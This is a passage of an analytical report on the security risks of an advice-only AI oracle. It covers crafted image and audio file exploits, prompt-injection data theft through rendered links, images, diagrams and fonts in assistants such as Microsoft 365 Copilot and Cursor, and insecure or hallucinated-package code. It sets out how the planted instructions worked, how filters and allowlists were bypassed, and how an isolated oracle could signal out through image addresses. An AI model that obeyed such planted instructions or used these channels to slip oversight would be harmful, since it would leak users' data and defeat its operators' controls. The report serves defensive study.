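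In August 2025, Apple fixed an out-of-bounds write in ImageIO, the component that reads image files on its devices (*About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2*, 2025). Apple had a report that the flaw may have been used in an "extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that attackers combined it with a WhatsApp flaw so that the victim didn't have to click anything.

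While looking for samples of that attack, Unit 42 found a different one. Image files dating back to July 2024 exploited a flaw in Samsung's image library to install spyware that could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy photos and contacts. The Hacker News' *Zero-Day to Deploy LANDFALL Android Spyware* (2025) places the likely targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. Unit 42 thinks the images may have worked without the user clicking anything but hasn't shown it. Someone reported the flaw privately to Samsung in September 2024, more than six months before the fix.

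These attacks continued in 2026. *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a September flaw in CoreGraphics, which draws images and PDFs on Apple devices. Apple again said that a sophisticated attacker may have used the flaw, and *CVE-2026-86950* (Intruder, 2026) shows that CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities a day after the fix. In the same month, Apple fixed an iMessage flaw that could be exploited without the user clicking anything, but researchers appear to have found it before any attacker did.

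Servers open images too. The security company Hacktron spent several months investigating the parsers for HEIF and AVIF, two newer image formats. It found that uploading a crafted image could have let it run code on systems at Slack and Meta and copy OpenAI's private code repositories. No user had to do anything, because the server processed the upload automatically.

### Audio

Audio decoders have the same kinds of memory error as image parsers. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.4.1 and iPadOS 18.4.1* (2025) describes a CoreAudio flaw that let a crafted audio stream run code and may have been used in another attack on selected people. OSV's *CVE-2025-31200* (2025), since withdrawn from the database, rated the flaw as needing no user action. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026) lists Apple's fixes for an ImageIO flaw that let a crafted image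 corrupt memory and a CoreAudio flaw that let a crafted audio file do the same.

The most detailed audio case is a demonstration by Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team targeted a Dolby decoder installed on most Android phones, mainly for film and television sound formats. People rarely send messages in those formats, but Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio before the user does anything, and the phone tries every decoder it has, so the transcription feature exposed the Dolby decoder to incoming messages.

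A researcher prepared for about three weeks, then found the flaw in less than two days. Project Zero estimates that turning it into a working attack took eight person-weeks, and that a second flaw, which gave control of the whole phone, took three more.

### Plain text

Text without markup is much safer, but not perfectly safe. In 2018 Apple fixed a memory error that crashed apps when they tried to display a single character of the Telugu script. A terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, is riskier because it treats some invisible characters as instructions. In 2019 an audit funded by Mozilla found that iTerm2, a popular Mac terminal, could be made to run commands just by displaying hostile text, and its developer fixed the flaw. Fonts are also files with their own parsers. Meta warned in 2025 that attackers may have exploited an out-of-bounds write in FreeType, a widely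 used font library, which newer versions have fixed. Such a flaw matters only if the answer includes its own font, as a PDF or web page can. An operator can reduce all three risks by removing control characters, allowing only the scripts the user needs, and displaying text in fonts already on the machine.

### Comparing the cases

| Kind of file | Product and flaw | Did the victim have to act? | Used in attacks? | Fix |
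|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Acrobat Reader, CVE-2026-34621 | Yes, by opening the file | Yes, from November 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
| Office document | Microsoft Office, CVE-2026-21509 | Yes, by opening the file | Yes | January 2026 |
| Image or PDF | Apple's image library, CVE-2021-30860 (FORCEDENTRY) | No | Yes, from February 2021 | 13 September 2021 |
| Image | libwebp, CVE-2023-4863 | Rated yes for Chrome | Yes | September 2023 |
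| Image | Samsung's image library, CVE-2025-21042 | Possibly not | Yes, from mid-2024 | April 2025 |
| Image | Apple ImageIO, CVE-2025-43300 | Not when combined with a WhatsApp flaw | Yes, according to Unit 42 | 20 August 2025 |
| Image or PDF | Apple CoreGraphics, CVE-2026-86950 | Rated yes | Apple says possibly; on CISA's list | 28 September 2026 |
| Image | HEIF and AVIF parsers, several flaws | No, the server opened the upload | Shown by researchers | Updates during 2026 |
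| Audio | Apple CoreAudio, CVE-2025-31200 | Rated no | Apple says possibly | 16 April 2025 |
| Audio | Dolby decoder, CVE-2025-54957 | No, on Android | Shown by researchers | Samsung, 12 November 2025; Pixel, 5 January 2026 |

Both attacks on document software needed somebody to open the file, while most of the image and audio attacks probably did not. The difference comes mostly from apps that decode images and audio on arrival but leave documents closed until someone opens them. It does not show that documents are safer for an oracle, because a user who wants the oracle's answer would open the file whatever its format.

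### Why the number of flaws is a poor guide

The number of flaws recorded for each format depends heavily on where people look for them, so having the fewest recorded flaws is mostly not a good reason to choose a format.

Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* (2026), for example, lists 20 flaws under WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser, and two under ImageIO. OpenAI's Codex Security has full or shared credit for nine of the 20. One of the two ImageIO flaws could let an attacker run code, which is worse than the browser crash Apple lists for most of the WebKit flaws. A month later, Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) counted 273 flaws in a single Apple release and linked the number to AI-assisted discovery. Apple was fixing those flaws, so a record count may mean its software was becoming safer.

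Google pays people to report flaws in Android's decoders and automatically tests many of those decoders with malformed files, but as far as Project Zero knows, the testing for Pixel phones did not cover the Dolby decoder. A format may therefore have no recorded vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them.

Even the unit of counting is unclear. OSV links the single libwebp flaw to 90 entries in 16 other series of advisories, most of them from Linux distributors, so adding up advisories would count one programming error many times.

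Severity ratings don't solve this, because vendors disagree about them. Android initially rated the Dolby flaw as moderate, while Samsung rated it critical. Dolby wrote in its advisory that the most common result was a crash or restart of the media player. Project Zero replied that this is true of even the worst memory errors, which is why most security teams rate a flaw by the most an attacker could achieve with it.

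Records of attacks are incomplete too. The Acrobat and Samsung attacks both went undetected for months.

### From crafted files to an AI's answers

The attackers in these cases controlled the bytes of the file, including the sizes, headers and other structural data that parsers rely on. An oracle poses the same danger only if it also controls those bytes. It doesn't control them when a trusted program saves its pixels or sound wave as a file.

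Having a trusted program write the file's structure removes most of the risk, though software can also fail on a well-formed file. In 2020, some Android phones crashed repeatedly when their owners set a particular landscape photograph as wallpaper, because the phones mishandled its colours. The photographer had not intended this. An oracle that controls only pixels could conceivably exploit such a flaw, but it would have far fewer flaws to choose from than one that controls the whole file.

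For a language model that can only write text, the riskiest file formats are those that are themselves text, such as SVG and EPS. EPS is an older drawing format in which the file is in effect a program that draws the picture, so opening the file means running that program. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports an October 2026 fix for flaws in the handling of EPS, JPEG and TIFF files, some of which let a crafted image execute commands. A picture that the model writes as text can therefore be less safe than ordinary text.

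Most of the other formats in the table are binary, so a model's written answer becomes such a file only if another program converts it. If a developer lets the model supply the raw bytes, the record of file attacks becomes relevant. If the technician runs a script from the oracle to produce the diagram, the script is a bigger risk than the viewer because it can do damage without exploiting a vulnerability.

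Current models have at least some of the skill required. Hacktron's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and report that AI agents cut the time from first probe to working attack to between one and three days. But the researchers had to find out which version of the software a target used, and some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. An oracle that answers once and never sees the result lacks this information and can't retry. It would do better if users told it which software they had and came back with error messages, as people who need technical help usually do.

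None of these advisories or reports describes a model's ordinary answer exploiting a parser. The images in Hacktron's research come closest, but people deliberately built them using the models as tools. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because advisories describe the flaw and seldom explain how someone produced the file. If a model's malformed file crashed a viewer, the user would also probably blame the viewer.

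Checking an oracle's files before release can add risk. A scanner that looks for hidden messages has to open each file, so it is the first program exposed to an attack. Making transcripts, thumbnails and search indexes also requires parsing the files, and Project Zero warns that new AI features on phones could greatly increase the amount of code an incoming file can reach. If the scanner runs on a machine with network access, a successful attack on it would give the oracle the connection its operators had denied it.

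### Defences and how well they work

The easiest defence is to open fewer kinds of file. Project Zero recommends that phones stop decoding uncommon audio formats automatically, and Hacktron recommends switching off HEIF and AVIF wherever a service doesn't need them. A phone maker has to handle whatever strangers send, but an oracle's operator can choose one image format and one audio format and reject everything else.

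Content disarm and reconstruction takes a file apart, discards scripts, macros and anything else not on a list of permitted contents, and builds a new file from what is left. It doesn't have to recognise an attack to remove it, so it can work against new attacks. As a kind of canonicalisation, it also removes some hidden payloads, although a watermark designed to survive compression would probably remain in the picture. Rebuilding a spreadsheet may remove its macros, but a diagram of three boxes would keep everything the technician needs.

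The program that rebuilds the file has to parse the original first, which can expose it to the same kind of attack. Many programs use the Pillow library to resize and re-save images, so its October 2026 flaws affected the sort of software that might do the rebuilding. Next.js, a framework for building websites, had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that attackers didn't need to log in to exploit sites that had AVIF optimisation turned on. Rebuilding should therefore happen on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. The advisories don't include figures for how many attacks rebuilding would have stopped, so the case for it rests on how it works rather than on measured success.

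A sandbox limits the damage by running the parser in a process with very few permissions. Project Zero's demonstration gives a rare estimate of how much this slows an attacker. On the Pixel 9, the Dolby decoder ran without a restriction that several other Android phones applied. Project Zero estimates that the restriction would have added at least one person-month to the eight person-weeks spent attacking the decoder. A second protection, which hides the memory location of the operating system's core, also did not work on Pixel phones. It would have added about six weeks to the three spent on the second flaw.

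These delays are useful against a small criminal group, but less so against a government or a very capable AI. A sandbox can also fail outright. Expert Insights describes the 2026 Acrobat Reader flaw as a way around the sandbox that let attackers steal files.

Automatic memory checks seem to work better. Apple compiles the same Dolby decoder with an option that makes the program check that every write stays within the memory reserved for it. Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone, because this check stops the out-of-bounds write. The comparison is nearly controlled, since both platforms have the same decoder and the same flaw, but it is only one case.

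Memory-safe languages such as Rust build these checks in. Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) estimates about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's Rust code, against roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which was in a parser for AVIF images and which Google fixed before release. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find other flaws. A machine-checked proof that a parser has no memory errors would give even stronger assurance.

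None of this protects a phone that hasn't received the fix. The first Android phone maker to patch the decoder did so 139 days after Project Zero reported the flaw to Dolby, and Pixel phones got the patch 54 days later. Details of the flaw were public for the last 82 of those days. An oracle's operator has only a few machines to look after and can update them much faster, provided a fix exists.

Memory safety also does not protect against active content. The Acrobat flaw was in the handling of JavaScript, which is a memory-safe language, and the Office flaw let a document bypass a security feature. A viewer that does not run scripts is a more direct remedy for files like these, and an oracle's answers rarely need scripts.

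## Incidents in which a displayed answer or diagram leaked data

An answer with active content can leak private data even if the software that opens it has none of the flaws that malicious files exploit. A chat window that turns markup into a link, a diagram or a remote picture may then contact another server.

The data travels in the web address. A server normally logs every address that anyone requests from it, so if the model writes an address containing a password and the window requests that address, the password appears in the log of whoever runs the server. This happens even if the server doesn't send a picture back.

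### The general chain

Suppose the technician's assistant can also read the company's files. A theft would then have four stages:

1. The assistant reads a document in which an outsider has planted an instruction.
2. It follows the instruction and collects private data, such as a password from another file.
3. It writes an answer with active content, whose address includes the password.
4. The chat window contacts the outsider's server, either automatically or when the technician clicks.

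Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted material and a way to send data out. By June 2025, Willison had seen this kind of theft in a dozen products.

An office assistant that can't read private files or outside emails is not much use, so vendors have concentrated on blocking the third thing the theft requires, a way to send the data out. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from the AI security blog Embrace The Red, argues that this is the only restriction a vendor can realistically enforce, because nobody has a reliable cure for prompt injection. In 2023, the blog reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft fixed it, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and many other assistants later fixed similar problems. Many of the leaks researchers have found since then get around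 such fixes.

### Invisible characters

Some text characters are invisible on screen. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes demonstrations from early 2024 that used them to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A malicious email or shared document made Copilot search for other emails and add their contents, in invisible characters, to a link in its answer. The link looked harmless, and the data reached the attacker only if the user clicked it. The demonstrations stole sales figures and one-time login codes. The blog mentions no real misuse.

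This is a hidden payload, but a crude one. A simple check finds these characters immediately and canonicalisation can delete them, whereas a watermark can be hard to detect even for a program looking for it.

Microsoft closed the first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity within a day. It opened an internal case the next month, after the blog had demonstrated a complete theft. By July the attack no longer worked and Copilot apparently no longer displayed the links, but Microsoft didn't answer a request to explain the fix.

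### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on the same product that needed no click. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with relevant documents and follow the email's instructions. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any emails or files it had fetched.

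The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. The first was a classifier for detecting prompt injection, which missed the email because the instructions seemed to address a human reader. The second was a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it didn't catch every way of writing a link in Markdown. The third was a content security policy, a list of the servers from which a web page may load material. One Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through it.

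The filter failed even though Markdown is one of the simplest markup languages. A filter works only if it parses the markup the same way the renderer does. If the renderer treats something as a link but the filter treats it as ordinary text, the link gets through.

Ravia's team at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

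*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case from public information. It reports that Microsoft now strips certain links and embedded images from content arriving from outside, and that the patches reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts.

Reddy and Gujral also judge which of eight defences would have prevented the leak. In their view, three defences that restrict web requests would have worked, as would asking a person to approve the use of outside content, but labelling untrusted text in the prompt would have failed on its own. They ran no experiments to test these judgements, and at least one looks wrong. Their table lists using only internal sources by default as a defence that fails, but they write elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second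 claim is more convincing because the planted instruction would never have reached the model.

### Diagrams that contact a server

Mermaid is a notation for describing boxes and arrows in a few lines of text, which a program then draws. It would suit the technician's request for a network diagram very well, but some versions of the drawing software also accepted links and remote images.

Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how Cursor, an AI code editor, could leak data. An instruction planted in a source file could make the assistant draw a diagram that sent out secret API keys, which programs use as passwords, or facts that Cursor had stored about the developer. The leak required no click, and the developer saw only the finished diagram, so they had no chance to see the data leaving.

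Cursor's makers learned of the flaw on 30 June 2025 and released a fix in version 1.3 a month later. The fix was incomplete, and version 1.7 closed further ways around it, according to MITRE's *Cursor* (2025), an entry in the CVE catalogue. Neither this entry nor the original one, MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), lists any known exploitation. Microsoft also had to update Mermaid, the same drawing software, in its Visual Studio programming tool, according to RedGem (2025).

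Both catalogue entries also warn that "a malicious model" could trigger the leak at will. In that case, no outsider would have to plant anything first.

The researcher Adam Logue found a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions in a spreadsheet made Copilot fetch the user's recent emails and draw a diagram that looked like a login button. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker. Cursor used the same diagram notation, but Red Hot Cyber notes that the attack there needed no click because Cursor's renderer loaded remote images.

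Microsoft fixed the vulnerability by stopping users from interacting with dynamic content in diagrams, according to daily.dev. Copilot can presumably still draw a convincing login button, but clicking it does nothing. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* dates the fix to 26 September 2025, six weeks after Logue's report.

### Previews and unfinished answers

In autumn 2025 Copilot gained a preview that displayed web pages inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but Embrace The Red found that it still loaded other outside resources, such as fonts, and a request for a font can carry data just as a request for an image can. Users normally had to open the preview themselves, but a planted instruction could get Copilot to open it without a click from the user. An attacker could then steal any email or message that Copilot could read. Microsoft finished the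 fix in March 2026, nearly five months after the first report.

The content security policy differed between the Microsoft products that hosted Copilot, so the same answer could leak data in one product but not in another.

Embrace The Red also planted a false entry in Copilot's long-term memory that made it leak passwords the user mentioned in later conversations. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. An oracle with no memory between questions, like the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose, would confine such an attack to one conversation.

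Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a theft that began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page carried out an instruction contained in the link. Emails, login codes, meeting details and company files could then leak without a second click.

Copilot had a safeguard that turned markup into harmless text, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The content security policy failed much as in EchoLeak, because it permitted requests to Microsoft's Bing search engine, which passed the request on.

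The timing of the click affects whether a human can check an oracle's answer first. In the invisible-character attack, the link was in the answer, so a suspicious reader could still refuse to click it. SearchLeak victims clicked before there was an answer to check.

Varonis doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions a fix on Microsoft's servers but no reports of active exploitation. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

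### Other assistants

Similar leaks have been found in other companies' products. Willison describes one in the email assistant Superhuman in early 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. This was possible because the content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms anyone can create. The company quickly issued a fix.

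EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Superhuman leak all went through a server that the vendor had approved. A list of reputable servers gives little protection if one of them forwards or stores whatever it receives.

Willison also cites a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a poisoned web page made Google's Antigravity code editor collect credentials and code. The security company Checkmarx found leaks through Markdown images in Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini, and suspects that most AI agents have similar problems. Varonis kept finding flaws in Copilot, and an article from UNU describes one in the consumer version that needed a single click. The researchers found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until it explained how to get around the block.

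### What the vendors switched off

| Case | What could leak | Was a click needed? | Known misuse | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Emails, sales figures, login codes | Yes, on a link in the answer | None reported | Links apparently no longer displayed |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Anything in Copilot's context | No | None, according to Microsoft | Reportedly strips some links and images from incoming content |
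| Diagrams in Cursor, 2025 | API keys, stored facts about the user | No | None listed | Closed the leak through remote images, in two updates |
| Diagrams in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Recent emails | Yes, on a fake login button | None reported | Removed interaction from diagrams |
| Web page preview, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Anything Copilot could read | No | None reported | Fixed, details not given |
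| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files | Yes, before the answer appeared | None reported | Fixed on Microsoft's servers, details not given |

Most of the known fixes disabled a display feature and did not restrict what the model could write. The model can still produce the markup for a link or a remote image, but the interface no longer acts on it.

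This approach has a big advantage over teaching the model to resist, because a window that can't load remote images won't load one even if an attacker has fooled the model. Detection tools can miss an attack, and the model can fail to follow hardened instructions. Microsoft (2025) describes using both alongside "deterministic blocking" of known ways to steal data, which Cyber Security News lists as image injection and malicious links.

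After Microsoft addressed leaks through images in 2023, researchers found leaks through links, then through a different image syntax, then through diagrams and fonts. Blocking known leaks one at a time is a weak defense because an attacker needs only one feature that can contact a server and that the vendor has missed.

Google and OpenAI have tried a broader defense. According to the blog Embrace The Red, their assistants automatically open only web addresses that a search index already lists as public. An address made up to carry a password won't be in the index. The blog recommends this method but warns that small amounts of data can still leak.

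These cases don't show how often leaks occur. Five of the six in the table concern one product, which has many users and attracts many researchers, and three of the six come from a single blog.

The absence of known misuse is mildly reassuring at best. Reddy and Gujral point out that an EchoLeak victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, and few people report those. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of an attack, so its statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a lack of user reports, but outsiders can't check it.

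### The OWASP guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, covers this problem in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The entry advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before a program uses it. It says they should also encode the output, which means replacing characters that a browser would treat as commands with ones it only displays. The right encoding depends on where the output goes, since web pages and databases treat different characters as commands. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy and logging that can reveal unusual output. In one of its examples, a planted instruction makes a web page summariser act against its user.

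This is good advice, but Copilot already had a content security policy and neutralised markup. The policy permitted too many servers, and Copilot neutralised the markup too late. Varonis recommends more specifically that a program clean an answer as it displays it, without waiting for the model to finish.

Prompt injection again ranks first on OWASP's list of ten LLM risks, released in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Improper output handling ranks last, according to SC Media.

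Displays still need attention despite that ranking, because a leak of this type belongs in several categories at once. Ravia places EchoLeak in three of them, with prompt injection as the best match. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new list also reflects the view that developers can't prevent prompt injection and should design systems on the assumption that it will succeed. If so, much of the practical defence has to come from limiting what the model can access and what the display does with its answers.

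### An oracle without a mailbox

All the assistants in these cases could read private mail, files or code. An oracle that can't search anything can expose much less data, since a thief could get only what users type or paste into the conversation. That may still include a good deal of sensitive data, such as passwords in a settings file that a technician pastes in to get help with a faulty server.

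For an oracle that its operators don't trust, the larger problem is the image request itself. The operators have cut the oracle off from the network, but if the window showing its answers loads remote images, the oracle can still send messages to a server whose owner is watching for them. These messages don't have to contain private data. The cases don't show that any model would do this unprompted, since a person supplied the instruction in every demonstration.

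A picture's web address can also carry a lot of data. Each letter or digit holds up to about 6 bits, so an address with 1,000 of them could hold nearly 6,000 bits. By Shannon's figures, that is more than twice the most that a 500-token reply in ordinary prose could hide. The hidden data doesn't have to resemble prose, because few readers look at a picture's address.

An oracle's operator can be much stricter than Microsoft, whose customers expect working links and previews. The operator can display every answer as plain text on a machine with no network connection. For diagrams, an isolated program can turn a short list of shapes and labels into a bitmap. These measures protect only the machine that has them, so if the technician copies the original markup into an email or a document on an ordinary laptop, the software there may turn it back into links and images.

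## Studies of insecure code given as advice

Showing every answer as plain text on an isolated machine blocks links and remote images, but it doesn't help if the answer is a program that a technician copies to a company server and runs. The program can delete files, change settings and contact other machines with the technician's permissions. Running it gives the advice-only AI the power to act that its operators withheld.

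With advice other than code, a person carries out each step. A technician told to delete last year's backups has to find them first, and may notice while looking that this year's are missing. A script deletes them in a second, and the technician may have read only the comment at the top before running it.

Nearly all the research on this subject concerns mistakes rather than sabotage. A security flaw is a hard mistake to notice because the program still works. If an arrow in a network diagram points the wrong way, somebody finds out when the backup fails, but a login page that also lets strangers in still works for its proper users, so they have no reason to complain.

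### Flaw rates in generated code

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce and colleagues is an early and much-cited test of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot completed 1,689 programs in situations where dangerous mistakes are common, and about 40% of the programs had a vulnerability. In a 2023 replication, the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

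Models have changed a great deal since then. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies, released between February 2024 and August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short tasks in five programming languages, for a total of 380,800 programs. Every task involved a security-sensitive operation, such as writing a user's message to a log, but the instructions didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it to check whether it was secure.

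For the companies' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the oldest. But Gemini's ability to write working code improved about as fast as its security, so the share of its programs that worked but were insecure hardly changed. An upgrade can also make a particular flaw more common. Older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for a user's text literally, while the newest ones write code that treats the text as a search pattern. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker tie up the computer with a pattern that takes too long to process.

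The result I would expect an oracle's designer to care about most concerns cryptographic signatures.

In tasks where a program had to check a signature, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires a program to name the signing method it will accept before reading a signed token, so nearly every Python program named one. Restricting what the code could express prevented most of these mistakes without any improvement in the models. Such restrictions only prevent mistakes that the library's designers foresaw.

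Flaw rates depend heavily on the test:

| Source | Code tested | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1,689 programs by Copilot | About 40% of programs |
| *Security of LLM-generated Code* | Answers from seven older tools to 81 Python prompts | At least 73% of snippets |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 119 tasks, 100 attempts per model | 13% to 28% of programs worked but were insecure (newest flagships) |

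The 73% comes from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which used a code scanner and GPT-4o to judge the snippets. The choice of judge affects such figures a lot. In a Copilot test cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 74%.

All these tests used tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, so their rates of insecure code are probably higher than those for ordinary programs. They also don't measure intent, because nobody gave the models a reason to sabotage the code. However, a high rate of accidental mistakes would make sabotage harder to recognize if a model did have a reason for it, because a reviewer who regularly finds missing checks would have little reason to treat one more as deliberate.

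### Programmers with and without an assistant

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, who might fix flaws in the model's code or might have written worse code alone. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 students and professionals security tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

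Later experiments have mostly not found the same harm:

| Source | Participants | Assistant | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Less secure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10% more critical security bugs |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | More secure on the harder problem only |
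| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini, free or paid | No significant difference |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot | No significant difference |

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. Developers built part of a website where users could register, log in and save links. Some used no AI, some the free version of Gemini and some the paid version. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 5 for avoiding five common kinds of flaw. Programming experience improved the score, but neither version of Gemini made a significant difference. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but possibly not a small one.

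In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had each participant do one Java task with Copilot and another without it. The easier task was to open a secure connection to a server, and everyone's program worked. The harder one was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 people managed it, in an average of 62 minutes, while 20 of 22 managed it with Copilot, in an average of 23.

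None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, but Copilot doubled the number of working, insecure programs for the harder task, from 10 to 20. This increased the potential for harm, because a program has to work before it can expose anyone's email. The usual measure, which compares only the security of finished code, would show no harm from Copilot because it leaves out this increase.

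Participants knew that the researchers would judge security, but they acknowledged that their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments, eight without Copilot and three with it. That difference could be due to chance. People are evidently overconfident about code they wrote without AI too.

Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later took 38 of the saved conversations and added a request to follow security best practices. Copilot then corrected an insecure choice of encryption standard in 13 of 14 programs, but it added a missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases and never mentioned several of the flaws in the Gmail task. A follow-up request about security is therefore worthwhile, but a user who treats the reply as a full security review will still miss many flaws.

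There is little published evidence on how well people catch deliberate flaws. However, Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when researchers had poisoned their coding tool.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. This is harmless at first because the installation fails, but it becomes dangerous when an outsider registers the invented name and uploads malicious code under it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

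As with a planted instruction, the outsider deliberately exploits the model's error. But here the outsider only has to guess which names the model will invent, and doesn't need to get any text in front of it.

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues made the standard measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations (*PackMonitor*, 2026). The overall rate of nonexistent packages was 19.7% (Churchill, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, 2026). The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

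The best models have improved only modestly on the figure for commercial models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that leading 2026 models invented names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. Even the model with the lowest rate invented 605 different names in response to 39,969 prompts. Outsiders had registered some of the names that models invented, at least one of them with malware.

Smaller models invent packages considerably more often than leading commercial ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including small open ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist. Giving the models relevant reference material before they answered, a method called retrieval, reduced this to 11.5%. An operator who runs a small model on an isolated machine for safety may therefore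 get more invented packages than one who uses a leading commercial model.

Misuse has begun, although its scale is unclear. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, using plausible names that a model might invent. A program that imported one could infect the computer with software for stealing data and controlling it remotely. This doesn't show how many victims there were or whether any model suggested the names. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate demonstration in which researchers used invented names to get code running through popular AI assistants.

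Churchill recounts a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. An AI agent recommended a package with an invented name that an attacker had already registered. The firm requires staff to check such packages by hand, and an engineer saw that this one was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

A program that only checks whether a package exists would have approved it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) shows the problem in models that run on a user's own computer. Its detector flagged 179 of 823 recommended packages as invented, but about half of the flagged names did exist on PyPI, and the detector had flagged them because their descriptions looked suspicious. Some of these were probably false alarms, since one appears to belong to Mozilla. An oracle's operator can avoid this guesswork by allowing only packages that somebody has already vetted, which applies the earlier idea of a list of permitted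 answers to one part of the program.

### Who reads the code

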